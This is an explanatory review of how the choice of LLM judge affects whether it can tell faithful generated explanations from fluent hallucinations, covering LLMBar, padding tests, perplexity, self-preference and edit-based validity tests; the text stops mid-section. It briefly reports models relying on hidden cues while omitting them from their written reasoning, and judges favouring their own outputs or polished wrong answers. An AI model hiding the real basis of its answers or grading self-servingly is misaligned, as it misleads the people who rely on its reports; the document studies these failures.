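# How the choice of judge model affects the validity of LLM grading of generated explanations

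## What an LLM judge grades and what a valid grade would mean

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually text written by another language model, called the generator. Researchers and companies began using LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write has no answer key that a simple program could check it against. Explanations, for example, have many acceptable wordings, whether the model is giving reasons for an answer, summarising a report or accounting for another system's decision.

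The practice took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with several thousand human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The votes recorded which answer people preferred, so this agreement doesn't establish whether a judge can tell a true explanation from a well-written false one. That ability may depend on the judge model.

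### How a judge produces a grade

A judge needs an item to grade and a criterion to grade it on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write this as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c the criterion and y the verdict. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe a version that also takes the type of grading and an optional reference, which is a trusted answer or annotation for comparison. The judge may also return reasons for the verdict and suggestions for improvement. All the inputs reach the model as text in a prompt, so a grade depends on the wording of the prompt as well as the model.

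In pointwise grading, the judge scores one text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the judge must reason step by step and then rate helpfulness, accuracy and clarity with a single whole number from 1 to 10. Because one number covers all three properties, clarity can make up for poor accuracy, and readers can't tell this from the score alone. In pairwise grading, the judge picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference, which helps most when the judge may lack the relevant facts.

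Zheng and colleagues pointed out early on that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of generators. Going from ten generators to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Pointwise scores avoid this problem, but they noted that such scores can miss small differences between two texts, and they expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

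### What an explanation must be faithful to

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what it explains. Generated explanations explain quite different things, so what a judge would have to look at depends on what is being explained.

The easiest case to picture is an explanation of a source document, such as a summary or an account of what a report found. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), for example, has an LLM judge grade competing summaries of the same document. A judge that has the document can in principle compare every sentence of a summary with it.

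An explanation can also account for an external decision, one made by a lender, a hospital or a separate computer model. The relevant facts are then the rule or process behind the decision. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) grades explanations of another model's decisions by simulatability, which is how well they help a reader predict what that model will do next.

A chatbot's explanation of its own answer has to agree with the model's reasoning. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call such texts self-explanations. They include the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before an answer (a chain of thought), lists of the words that supposedly mattered most, and statements of what would have changed the answer. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with, because the model's computation involves billions of parameters and is often proprietary.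 *Faithful or Fabricated?* recounts experiments in which models relied on hidden cues to reach an answer but left those cues out of their written reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because a model's output varies from run to run.

Finally, an explanation may describe an internal feature of a model, such as what one artificial neuron responds to. The system in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) uses a tool that finds the images that activate a neuron most and writes a short phrase for what they share, such as "water". The system then picks the ten neurons that most influenced an image classifier's decision and has GPT-4 turn their phrases into a paragraph of reasons, such as that the classifier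 chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half of the picture and mountains in the upper half. A wrong description of a neuron therefore becomes a wrong reason in the explanation.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fluency

An invented example shows how an explanation can have one of these properties without another. A lender refuses a loan only because the applicant's income is below the lender's minimum. The lender does not consider savings. Two generators each write an explanation for the applicant.

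Explanation A: "Loan is refused, reason is the income, this being less than the limit that there is."

Explanation B: "We considered your application with care. Your income currently falls below our lending limit, and your modest savings would leave you little protection against an unexpected expense."

A is true but clumsily written. B reads well, but it wrongly gives the savings as a reason. This is a hallucination, meaning a statement that the thing explained does not support.

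Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Most later work uses this distinction. Agarwal and colleagues define the two terms in nearly the same way but tie plausibility to coherence with human reasoning. Both papers define them for explanations of a model's behaviour, but the distinction also applies to summaries and explanations of loan decisions, where faithfulness means accurately reflecting the document or the lender's rule.

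*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) proposes measuring faithfulness as the difference between the factors an explanation implies were influential and the factors that really were. In the loan example, only income influenced the decision. A implies just that, while B implies that both income and savings did. Changing the application would show which is right, because the refusal would stand if the applicant's savings were higher but not if their income were above the limit. The comparison also shows why it is not enough to check whether an explanation contains the true reason. A judge that checked only for the income limit would give A and B the same mark, even though B also includes a factor that had no influence.

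Fluency is narrower than plausibility: it is how smooth and natural the prose is, whatever the content. The human raters for SummEval, a widely used collection of graded summaries, judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that gave this task to LLM judges and found that none used the original definition unchanged. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, one wrote its own, and one kept the original wording but described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

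People can rate two explanations as equally fluent when one is far more faithful, so even an accurate fluency score may not reflect the difference at all. Wojciechowski and colleagues had ten people rate the fluency of explanations from their own system and from an image-captioning system on a scale of 1 to 5, and both averaged 4.17. Annotators then covered the parts of each picture that an explanation had named as the reason, and the researchers ran the classifier again. Covering those parts should change the classifier's decision if they drove it, and it did for 88% of the examples with the new system's explanations and 50% with the captions. When annotators used the explanations to choose which neurons to switch off, the figures were 66% and 20%. This was a small study with human raters, and it did not test how an LLM judge would score the same texts.

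Plausibility and faithfulness can also go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to grade the plausibility of explanations against human-written references, measured faithfulness separately with a causal test on the models that wrote the explanations, and found a positive correlation between the two, though on a small sample. If this holds more widely, a judge that responds only to plausibility would be harder to spot, because it would agree with a faithfulness test much of the time and fail on cases like B, where a believable reason is false. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. In their example, a court relies on a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

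### Reliability and construct validity

In measurement theory, faithfulness is a construct, meaning a property that evaluators cannot observe directly and must infer from something they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, for which researchers may use income as a proxy. Income can mislead because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. A judge's score is likewise a proxy for faithfulness. Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is the degree to which the judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same item again.

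A judge can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading a hundred times without measuring the temperature. Chen and colleagues make this comparison, and they require a valid judge's verdict to change when an edit changes the graded property and to stay the same when an edit leaves that property alone. A judge that gives every explanation 8 out of 10 fails in the same way as the thermometer. The problem is less obvious in a judge that always picks the more polished of two texts, because its verdicts vary from pair to pair, even though it picks the same text every time it sees a given pair.

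Averaging repeated grades does not remove this error, because it is systematic. Random error raises some measurements and lowers others, so it mostly cancels out over many measurements, but systematic error shifts them all in the same direction. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, which people overstate, men more than women. Averaging many such reports would not give the true height. Likewise, averaging ten runs of a judge that favours polish would reduce the noise but keep the preference for B.

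A reliability coefficient computed from a judge's verdicts may reflect how varied the graded answers are more than how reliable the judge is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a model grade short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how similarly the checklist points rank the answers. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. It depended largely on how varied the answers were, and in simulations a judge with a fixed error rate could produce values from 0.01 to 0.68. The study graded answers rather than explanations, but the argument rests on the arithmetic of the coefficient, so it applies equally to explanations. Studies also differ in what they mean by "reliability". *When the Judge Changes,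 So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy as one part of it, while elsewhere accuracy belongs under validity.

A grade can be invalid because the criterion is wrong, whichever model is the judge. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) prints a prompt for grading the faithfulness of explanations from 0 to 10. The prompt defines faithfulness as matching the model's behaviour, not telling a persuasive story. Yet it awards up to 4 of the 10 points for "mechanistic plausibility", which means describing a believable internal cause in a coherent causal story. An invented cause can earn those points if it is believable enough. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found a related fault in the grading of a system of several cooperating models. The study was meant to count false assertions, but its judge counted any statement incompatible with the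 facts, including those in which one model reported another's mistake. The labels of three capable judges reproduced the error under the same scoring, so a better judge would not have helped.

### What the use of judges takes for granted

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that the case for LLM judges rests on four assumptions, namely that judges can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money. It is a position paper based on commonly cited work in summarisation, data annotation and safety. It identifies where the assumptions can fail but does not estimate how often they fail for explanations. The problems it raises with scale and cost include judges that share a model family with the systems they grade and the displacement of paid annotators. The first two assumptions bear directly on what a grade means.

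Researchers usually justify replacing human raters with an LLM judge by showing that the judge's scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings are themselves questionable, since studies define the same criterion differently or leave it undefined. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later framework for documenting judges, adds that correlation with a chosen standard captures only one aspect of validity. It recommends that evaluators define the concept they want to measure before they write criteria for it.

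The objection is even stronger for explanations of a model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should not be used to grade faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. If they are right that human ratings measure plausibility instead, then so do the grades of a judge that matches those ratings perfectly. The argument is weaker when people can inspect the facts. Someone who has the lender's rule can see that it doesn't use savings, and so can check B against the rule rather than their own sense of what sounds right.

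Those who assume that LLMs are capable judges often reason that a model that can do a task can also tell good work from bad. Others argue that comparing two texts may be easier than writing one, so even a model that does the task poorly might judge it well. Chehbouni and colleagues are not persuaded, and cite evidence that LLM judges apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt and conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

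### Judge capability

Judge capability, then, has to mean how well a judge can check a particular property on a particular set of items. Model size and general benchmark scores are only proxies for it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had two judge models from the same company try to solve a small programming task three times each. The larger, more expensive model succeeded once, and the smaller one succeeded every time. The study covered four coding tasks and no explanations, so it shows that a larger model can do worse than a smaller one, but not how often this happens. A weak judge is one whose capability is too low for the property and items it is grading, and the same model may be a strong judge of something else.

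A model that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths question that GPT-4 solved correctly on its own but graded wrongly because the answers it was given misled it.

In the loan example, a valid faithfulness judge must prefer A or give it the higher score. To do this for the right reason, it needs the record of the decision (the lender's rule and the applicant's figures). It must break B into claims, check each one against the record, find that nothing there supports the remark about savings, and give that more weight than B's better prose. A fairly modest model might manage this for a one-line rule, but no model can do it without the record, because lenders often do care about savings and nothing in B's wording shows that the remark was invented. A judge without the record could still pick A, for example because it tends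 to favour shorter texts, and its verdict on this one pair would look the same as a valid one.

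## Why a weak judge can prefer a fluent hallucination

A judge comparing two explanations can assess their grammar, tone and confidence from the text alone. To grade faithfulness, it has to check each claim against the source or record. If it fails to do this correctly, it has little information about which explanation is faithful.

A weak judge usually has to give a verdict even when its check reveals little about which text is faithful. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, told their judges not to answer that both texts were good or that neither was. A judge in this position relies on other differences between the texts, often how well they read. If prose quality were unrelated to faithfulness, it would be right about half the time. But when the unfaithful text is better written, like explanation B in the loan example,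 the judge is right less than half the time.

### A simple model of the choice

A small model makes this argument more exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the judge forms an overall impression of each explanation and picks the one with the higher impression. Let v be the strength of the check, meaning how far it favours the faithful text. Let f be the fluency advantage of the unfaithful rival. Add a random error with standard deviation σ, which covers quirks of the item and variation from run to run. The faithful text wins when v − f plus the error is above zero. If the error follows a normal distribution, the chance of this is

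Φ((v − f)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When v equals f, the chance is 50%.

With f = 0.5 and σ = 1, a judge with a weak check (v = 0.2) picks the faithful text 38% of the time, compared with 93% for a judge with a strong check (v = 2). The table also includes pairs in which the rival reads equally well or worse.

| Strength of check (v) | Rival reads worse (f = −0.5) | Equally well (f = 0) | Rival reads better (f = 0.5) |
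|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 58% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| 1 | 93% | 84% | 69% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 93% |

The judge with v = 0.2 is right 76% of the time when the faithful text is also the better written one, but only 38% of the time when the unfaithful text is better written. Someone who tested it only on the first kind of pair might think it adequate. Even a judge that does no checking (v = 0) is right on 69% of those pairs.

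Collecting more data doesn't correct a judge's bias toward fluent hallucinations. Suppose an evaluator compares a faithful but clumsy generator with a fluent one that is prone to hallucination on 1,000 pairs, and the judge prefers the faithful one in 38% of them. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 1000), or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 41%. With 100 pairs, the interval would have been about 28% to 48%. The larger sample makes the wrong ranking look more certain because the interval accounts for sampling error but not for whether the judge is valid.

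Reducing the noise can make a weak judge less accurate. If averaging several runs halved σ, the weak judge would prefer the faithful text 27% of the time instead of 38%, because some of its correct choices had been due to random error.

The model simplifies by adding v and f as though they were independent, when good prose might also make a judge check less carefully. A single accuracy figure is also not enough to separate v from f. A judge with a weak check (v = 0.2, f = 0.5) has an accuracy of 38%, but so does a judge with a stronger check that gives polish much more weight (v = 1, f = 1.3). Replacing the judge may change either v or f.

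### LLMBar: surface appeal against correctness

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to test roughly this conflict. It has 419 pairs of answers to instructions. In the 319 "adversarial" pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it but tends to look better. The other 100 pairs, labeled "natural", come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers edited or discarded pairs from these collections if neither answer was objectively better.

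In the largest group of adversarial pairs, 134 in all, each instruction was matched with a similar but different one from the same dataset. A fairly weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. The judge therefore compared a plain answer to the original instruction with a more polished answer to a slightly different one.

Some of the pairs were written by hand. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer is a single sentence saying that there was an independence referendum. The other answer is a well-written paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement that never mentions the referendum. In another pair, a student wants a detailed plan for a science project, and the better formatted of the two plans is for building a time machine.

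With a plain prompt that asked only for a choice, five judges had the following accuracy. The adversarial figure averages four groups of pairs.

| Judge | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% |

ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B were right on nearly four in five natural pairs but fewer than one in three adversarial pairs, as the model predicts for a judge with a weak check. On the 134 pairs with a neighbouring instruction, they fell to 18% and 19%, while GPT-4 scored 64%. Falcon scored near 50% for a different reason. It gave the same verdict in both orders on only 40% of the adversarial pairs, so it was largely responding to which answer came first.

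The selection of pairs lowered ChatGPT's score, because Zeng and colleagues collected eight verdicts from ChatGPT judges on each candidate pair and dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right. LLaMA-2-70B was not used in this filtering and scored almost the same, which suggests that the weakness was not unique to ChatGPT. But if LLaMA-2-70B has similar faults, the filtering would have lowered its score too. None of these figures estimates how often a judge errs on ordinary text.

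Better prompts helped GPT-4, the stronger judge, more than they helped ChatGPT. The best combination gave the judge explicit rules and had it write its own criteria and reference answer before deciding. With it, GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose to 82.8%, while ChatGPT's rose to only 38.9%, well below chance. By comparison, two experts agreed on 95% of a sample of these pairs.

Zeng and colleagues also tested judges on MT-Bench and two other preference datasets, where the judges performed similarly. A researcher choosing a judge by its agreement with ordinary preference votes would have had little reason to pay thirty times as much for GPT-4 as for ChatGPT.

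The result carries over to explanations only partly, because LLMBar's labels record whether an answer follows an instruction, not whether it is true or faithful to anything. On most LLMBar pairs, the judge can spot an answer that misses the point by rereading the instruction in the prompt. Checking an explanation often also requires a source document, a decision record or expert knowledge. This should make explanations harder to grade than LLMBar pairs, but the filtering also made LLMBar harder than everyday grading, which works in the opposite direction.

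### Newer judges on the same pairs

The judges above date from 2023. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested newer judges on LLMBar, including several sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. Over all 419 pairs, accuracy was 0.463 for the version with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.617 for the 4-billion version and 0.678 for the 32-billion version. GLM-5.1, from another model family, reached 0.900.

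These figures combine natural and adversarial pairs, which obscures how badly the smallest judge did on the adversarial ones. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 0.463 means 194 correct verdicts. If it got at least half of the 100 natural pairs right, it got at most 144 of the 319 adversarial pairs right, or 45%. If it matched ChatGPT's 79% on the natural pairs, the adversarial figure would be 36%. So judges that fall below chance on such pairs are still in use, at least among small models chosen because they are cheap to run. Weighting the 2023 results by the number of pairs gives about 76% for GPT-4 and 40% for ChatGPT, so GLM-5.1 appears to be a clear advance, although the two studies used different prompts.

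The study compared each judge with the next larger one in its family, for 18 comparisons in total. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters remained significant, on LLMBar and on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers. The later steps were too small or too uneven to confirm individually, but this doesn't mean that size stopped mattering at 4 billion. On LLMBar, the confidence intervals for the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges are far apart (0.416 to 0.511 against 0.632 to 0.721). GLM-5.1's lead can't be attributed to size, because that model differs from Qwen3 in many other ways.

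On PandaLM, a broad collection of pairwise preferences, the smallest Qwen3 judge scored 0.779 and the largest 0.769. This may be because the better answers in PandaLM also tend to read better, so a judge that checks them poorly would still usually choose correctly. The study did not test this explanation.

The researchers also added a fixed piece of generic, harmless padding to answers and checked whether verdicts changed. Their measure of this bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for a series of judges from the company MiniMax. Even 0.13 is well above zero for text that should have made no difference. The MiniMax judges were also more accurate on LLMBar. These results, from eight judges in two families, show an association between accuracy and resistance to padding but not its cause.

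### Length correlations and padding tests

A large study seems to point the other way. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on the 2,391 comparisons in MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The largest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the judges had correlations below 0.005. The researchers suggest that people validating a judge with a standard pairwise prompt no longer need to make length bias a main concern. If judges have stopped rewarding length, they may also have stopped rewarding polish.

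MiniMax-M2.7 appears in both studies. Its length correlation was 0.0004, yet padding affected the MiniMax judges at a rate of about 0.13. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but both results could be right because they measure different things.

A padding test compares an answer with a padded copy of it, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the padding. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) similarly defines bias as a change in the judge's average score after an edit that preserves the answer's facts and logic. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a harsher version of the test, in which the padding repeats sentences already in the answer. The padded text is then longer and strictly worse, so a judge that prefers it has made a mistake.

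A correlation between answer length and a judge's verdicts can miss a length bias because answers of different lengths also differ in quality. If longer answers in a dataset contain slightly more errors, a judge that rewards length and penalizes errors could show zero correlation and still change its verdict when someone pads an answer. Padding may also win some verdicts for the padded answer and lose others. These changes offset each other in a correlation, but a count of changed verdicts includes both.

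A judge can also appear to favor length when it doesn't. *Caesar* (2026), which presents a system for researching questions on the web, found a correlation of 0.47 between the length of an output and its score across all the systems it compared. Within the group of systems most like Caesar, the correlation was −0.13. The more thorough systems wrote longer and better reports, so pooling them with shallow systems made length appear to raise scores. The −0.13 doesn't rule out a bias toward length either, because the longer reports in that group may have been worse.

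Norman and colleagues' correlations are also too small to rank the judges by. In a sample of 2,391 pairs of unrelated values, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. The researchers caution against generalising because they used one prompt and switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of the models that have it. Their result is good evidence that length did not noticeably influence verdicts on MT-Bench under those conditions, but it does not show how the same judges would treat a fluent falsehood no longer than the competing answer.

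### Familiarity, measured as perplexity

One proposal is that a judge favours fluent text because the text is predictable to it. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted a whole text, and a low value means that the text is familiar to that model. It equals e raised to the negative average log-probability of the text's tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

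This could favour hallucinations as well as smooth prose. In the loan example, explanation A's odd phrasing ("the limit that there is") is hard to predict, while B's remark about modest savings would be both easy to predict and believable because it is what one expects a lender to write.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) studied perplexity to explain why judges tend to overrate their own writing. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on, calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers for each judge, and compared how often the judge and the voters chose the first answer at each level of difference. Five of the six judges in the main comparison leaned towards the answer with lower perplexity, and four leaned that way more strongly than people did. Later Llama models did so too. When perplexity was equal, most of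 the judges treated their own text much like anyone else's.

The evidence from that study is observational. The researchers didn't rewrite answers to make them more or less predictable while keeping their content the same, and predictable answers may differ from unpredictable ones in many other ways, including real quality. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference.

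Later work on self-preference only partly supports the idea. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges gave text from their own model family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for other text, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for this familiarity shrank the estimated effect of shared family by 61%, though according to the study this is not the share of the effect that familiarity causes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted even among the most familiar quarter of outputs. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Something besides perplexity seems to be involved, at least for code.

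*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) compared human ratings on eight datasets with perplexity and with the scores that judge models gave when prompted. For fluency, perplexity correlated better with human ratings (0.43) than the prompted scores did (about 0.31). For groundedness, which was rated in a set of conversations, perplexity barely correlated with human ratings (0.007 to 0.108 across four open models), while GPT-4 Turbo's prompted scores reached 0.32 to 0.37. The study did not correlate judges' scores with perplexity, so it provides no evidence that judges follow it. The results do indicate that a judge that followed perplexity would grade fluency tolerably but groundedness very poorly.

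### Training on human preferences

Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of model outputs and train the model to produce outputs that score well. If people give higher ratings to outputs that sound confident, a judge trained this way may learn to do the same.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's tone affects the errors that human judges find. Language models answered the same requests under different hidden instructions, some calling for an authoritative and persuasive tone and others for a cautious and uncertain one. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the tone was assertive.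 They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer.

The researchers set the tone themselves, so this is experimental evidence that an assertive style makes people worse at noticing errors. But the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, so the researchers' own error counts are needed for the comparison.

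Hosking and colleagues asked one group to score overall quality and another to identify specific errors. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. A model trained on ratings like these would learn to give considerable weight to a confident tone and little to invented details.

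The evidence is weaker for extending this argument from human raters to LLM judges. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, was more assertive at a given level of quality than a commercial model trained on preference scores by a different method. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differed in other ways. They also studied how the models wrote, not how they graded.

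Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models, which are models trained on preference data to score outputs, on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The one trained on human preferences judged 38.0% of the pairs correctly, and the one trained on language models' preferences judged 31.1% correctly. Both did worse than chance, so the problem was not specific to human raters. This comparison doesn't show whether preference training caused the errors, because that would require testing the same model on the same pairs before and after the training.

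### Missing knowledge

The remaining proposed explanation is that a weak judge may be unable to recall or work out the right answer, and so has no basis for marking a wrong one down.

Murugadoss and colleagues had judges rate the logical correctness of solutions to reasoning and coding tasks without a reference answer. GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 was able to give bad solutions low scores, while the other judges mostly rated illogical solutions as very good. We would expect this if the weaker judges could not solve the problems, but GPT-4 differs from them in more than knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

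A better test is to give the same judge the information it lacks. Zeng and colleagues did this with Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for grading, by running it on LLMBar with and without reference answers written by GPT-4. With the references, it was clearly above chance on the adversarial pairs, and the researchers describe the references as important to its performance. When ChatGPT wrote its own reference, its accuracy on those pairs rose only from 30.6% to 31.7%. That makes sense if the judge fails because it doesn't know what a good answer looks like.

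Of the proposed causes, missing knowledge therefore has the most direct causal evidence from LLM judges. This evidence is still limited because it comes from a few models grading answers to instructions. A reference may also help in ways other than supplying facts, such as clarifying what the instruction required. The causes may work together. A judge that lacks the facts has to grade on other features of the answer, and familiarity or a learned preference for confident prose would determine which ones.

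### Varying fluency and faithfulness separately

A direct experiment on explanations would vary faithfulness and polish independently. Researchers would write four versions of each explanation: faithful and polished, faithful and clumsy, unfaithful and polished, and unfaithful and clumsy. Polishing would change the wording but none of the claims. The same judge would then compare the versions in pairs.

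In the model, pairs that differ only in faithfulness give v/σ, and pairs that differ only in polish give f/σ. Suppose a judge picks the faithful version 58% of the time when the prose is equal, and the polished version 69% of the time when the content is equal. The model then predicts that a faithful but clumsy explanation will beat an unfaithful, polished one 38% of the time. A lower observed rate would suggest that polish also interferes with the judge's check for faithfulness.

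LLMBar contains the conflicting pairs, but not matched versions of the same answer, and it tests instruction following. Hosking and colleagues varied style and tracked errors, but their raters were people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests LLM judges of summaries, but it keeps the texts fixed and changes the labels showing which kind of system wrote each one. It therefore measures how much a judge relies on the label, not how it responds to the prose.

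Knowing v and f separately would help an evaluator decide what to change. If the judge's check is weak, the judge needs better information or has to be replaced with a more capable one. If the check is sound but the judge gives polish too much weight, rewriting both explanations in the same plain style before grading might be enough, as long as the rewriting doesn't change their claims.

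## Resisting changes of style and noticing changes of content

A judge that prefers explanation B in the loan example may be penalising A's clumsy prose or missing B's false reason. Researchers can tell these failures apart by editing only the style or only the content of an explanation and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Chen and colleagues define a probability for each kind of edit. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and J(Tx) its verdict after an edit T.

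- Invariance, S, is the probability that J(Tx) = J(x) when the edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
- Construct sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(Tx) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

An ideal judge scores 1 on both. The property being graded, not the size of the edit, determines which group an edit belongs to. Rewriting a whole paragraph in a more formal register changes its tone but not its faithfulness, while replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false. S and R also depend on the texts and edits in the test, so they are hard to interpret unless researchers report what they edited and how.

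In the loan example, an invariance test could rewrite A as "We refused the loan because your income is below our minimum." The reason is the same, so the judge's verdict on faithfulness should be too. If the grade goes up, the judge had been penalising awkward prose. A sensitivity test could add "and because your savings are modest" to the rewritten sentence. The lender ignores savings, so a judge that keeps its verdict has missed a false reason. A subtler edit would replace "the loan" with "any loan", a wider claim that the record doesn't support because it covers a single application.

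By this definition, R counts a change of verdict in either direction. A judge would count as sensitive even if it raised its grade because the remark about savings made the explanation seem more thorough. A test for fluent hallucinations should therefore count only changes in the right direction.

### Why neither number is enough

A judge that gives every explanation 8 out of 10 resists every change of style (S = 1) but responds to no change of content (R = 0). A judge that changes its verdict after every edit, even a moved comma, has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither judge can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, yet each has a perfect score on one measure, and averaging S and R gives both 0.5.

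A less extreme case is a judge that changes its verdict after a random 30% of edits, whether they change style or content. It has R = 0.30 and S = 0.70. An R of 0.30 is therefore not evidence of sensitivity on its own and has to be compared with 1 − S, the rate at which the judge changes its verdict when it shouldn't. If S were 0.98, the same R would mean that the judge changed its verdict 15 times as often after changes of content as after changes of style.

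Comparing judges is also difficult because many can trade S for R. Suppose a judge grades from 0 to 10 and an evaluator counts 7 or more as "faithful". Moving that cut-off changes how many edits push a text across it, which affects both S and R. The judge with the higher R may simply be more sensitive to edits of both style and content. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that judges should be compared at the same level of S.

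Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 step-by-step solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had approved every step. They used a language model to replace one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical one. Three judges then assessed whether the replacement followed from the earlier steps, and later did the same for the original step.

| Judge | Illogical steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Difference (points) |
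|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more illogical steps than any other judge but ranks last once false alarms are subtracted. The subtraction is only a rough correction, since it doesn't show how many illogical steps DeepSeek-V3.1 would catch if it raised as few false alarms as o4-mini. The false alarms were also on unaltered steps rather than steps with changed style, so their rate is similar to 1 − S but not identical.

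### Seven judges on scientific claims

Chen and colleagues measured S and R for judges that grade whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They began with sentences that stayed within the evidence and had a language model make one small edit to each. A model from a different family checked that each edit kept the facts the same and changed only the intended aspect of the claim.

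Some edits widened the scope of a claim, so that a finding about one river basin might become a finding about all basins. Others made the claim stronger without widening it, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves", adding "substantially", or deleting the conditions under which the effect appeared.

Three human annotators decided whether each edit had changed the claim, and they confirmed 246 of 288 content edits. They saw both sentences in random order, along with the evidence, and did not know which was the original. An earlier version of the procedure used a model for this decision. The model rejected all 12 of the strength edits it checked, and its responses described each change but treated it as unimportant. Filtering the edits this way would have kept only those that a model could already detect, which would have made the judges look better than they were.

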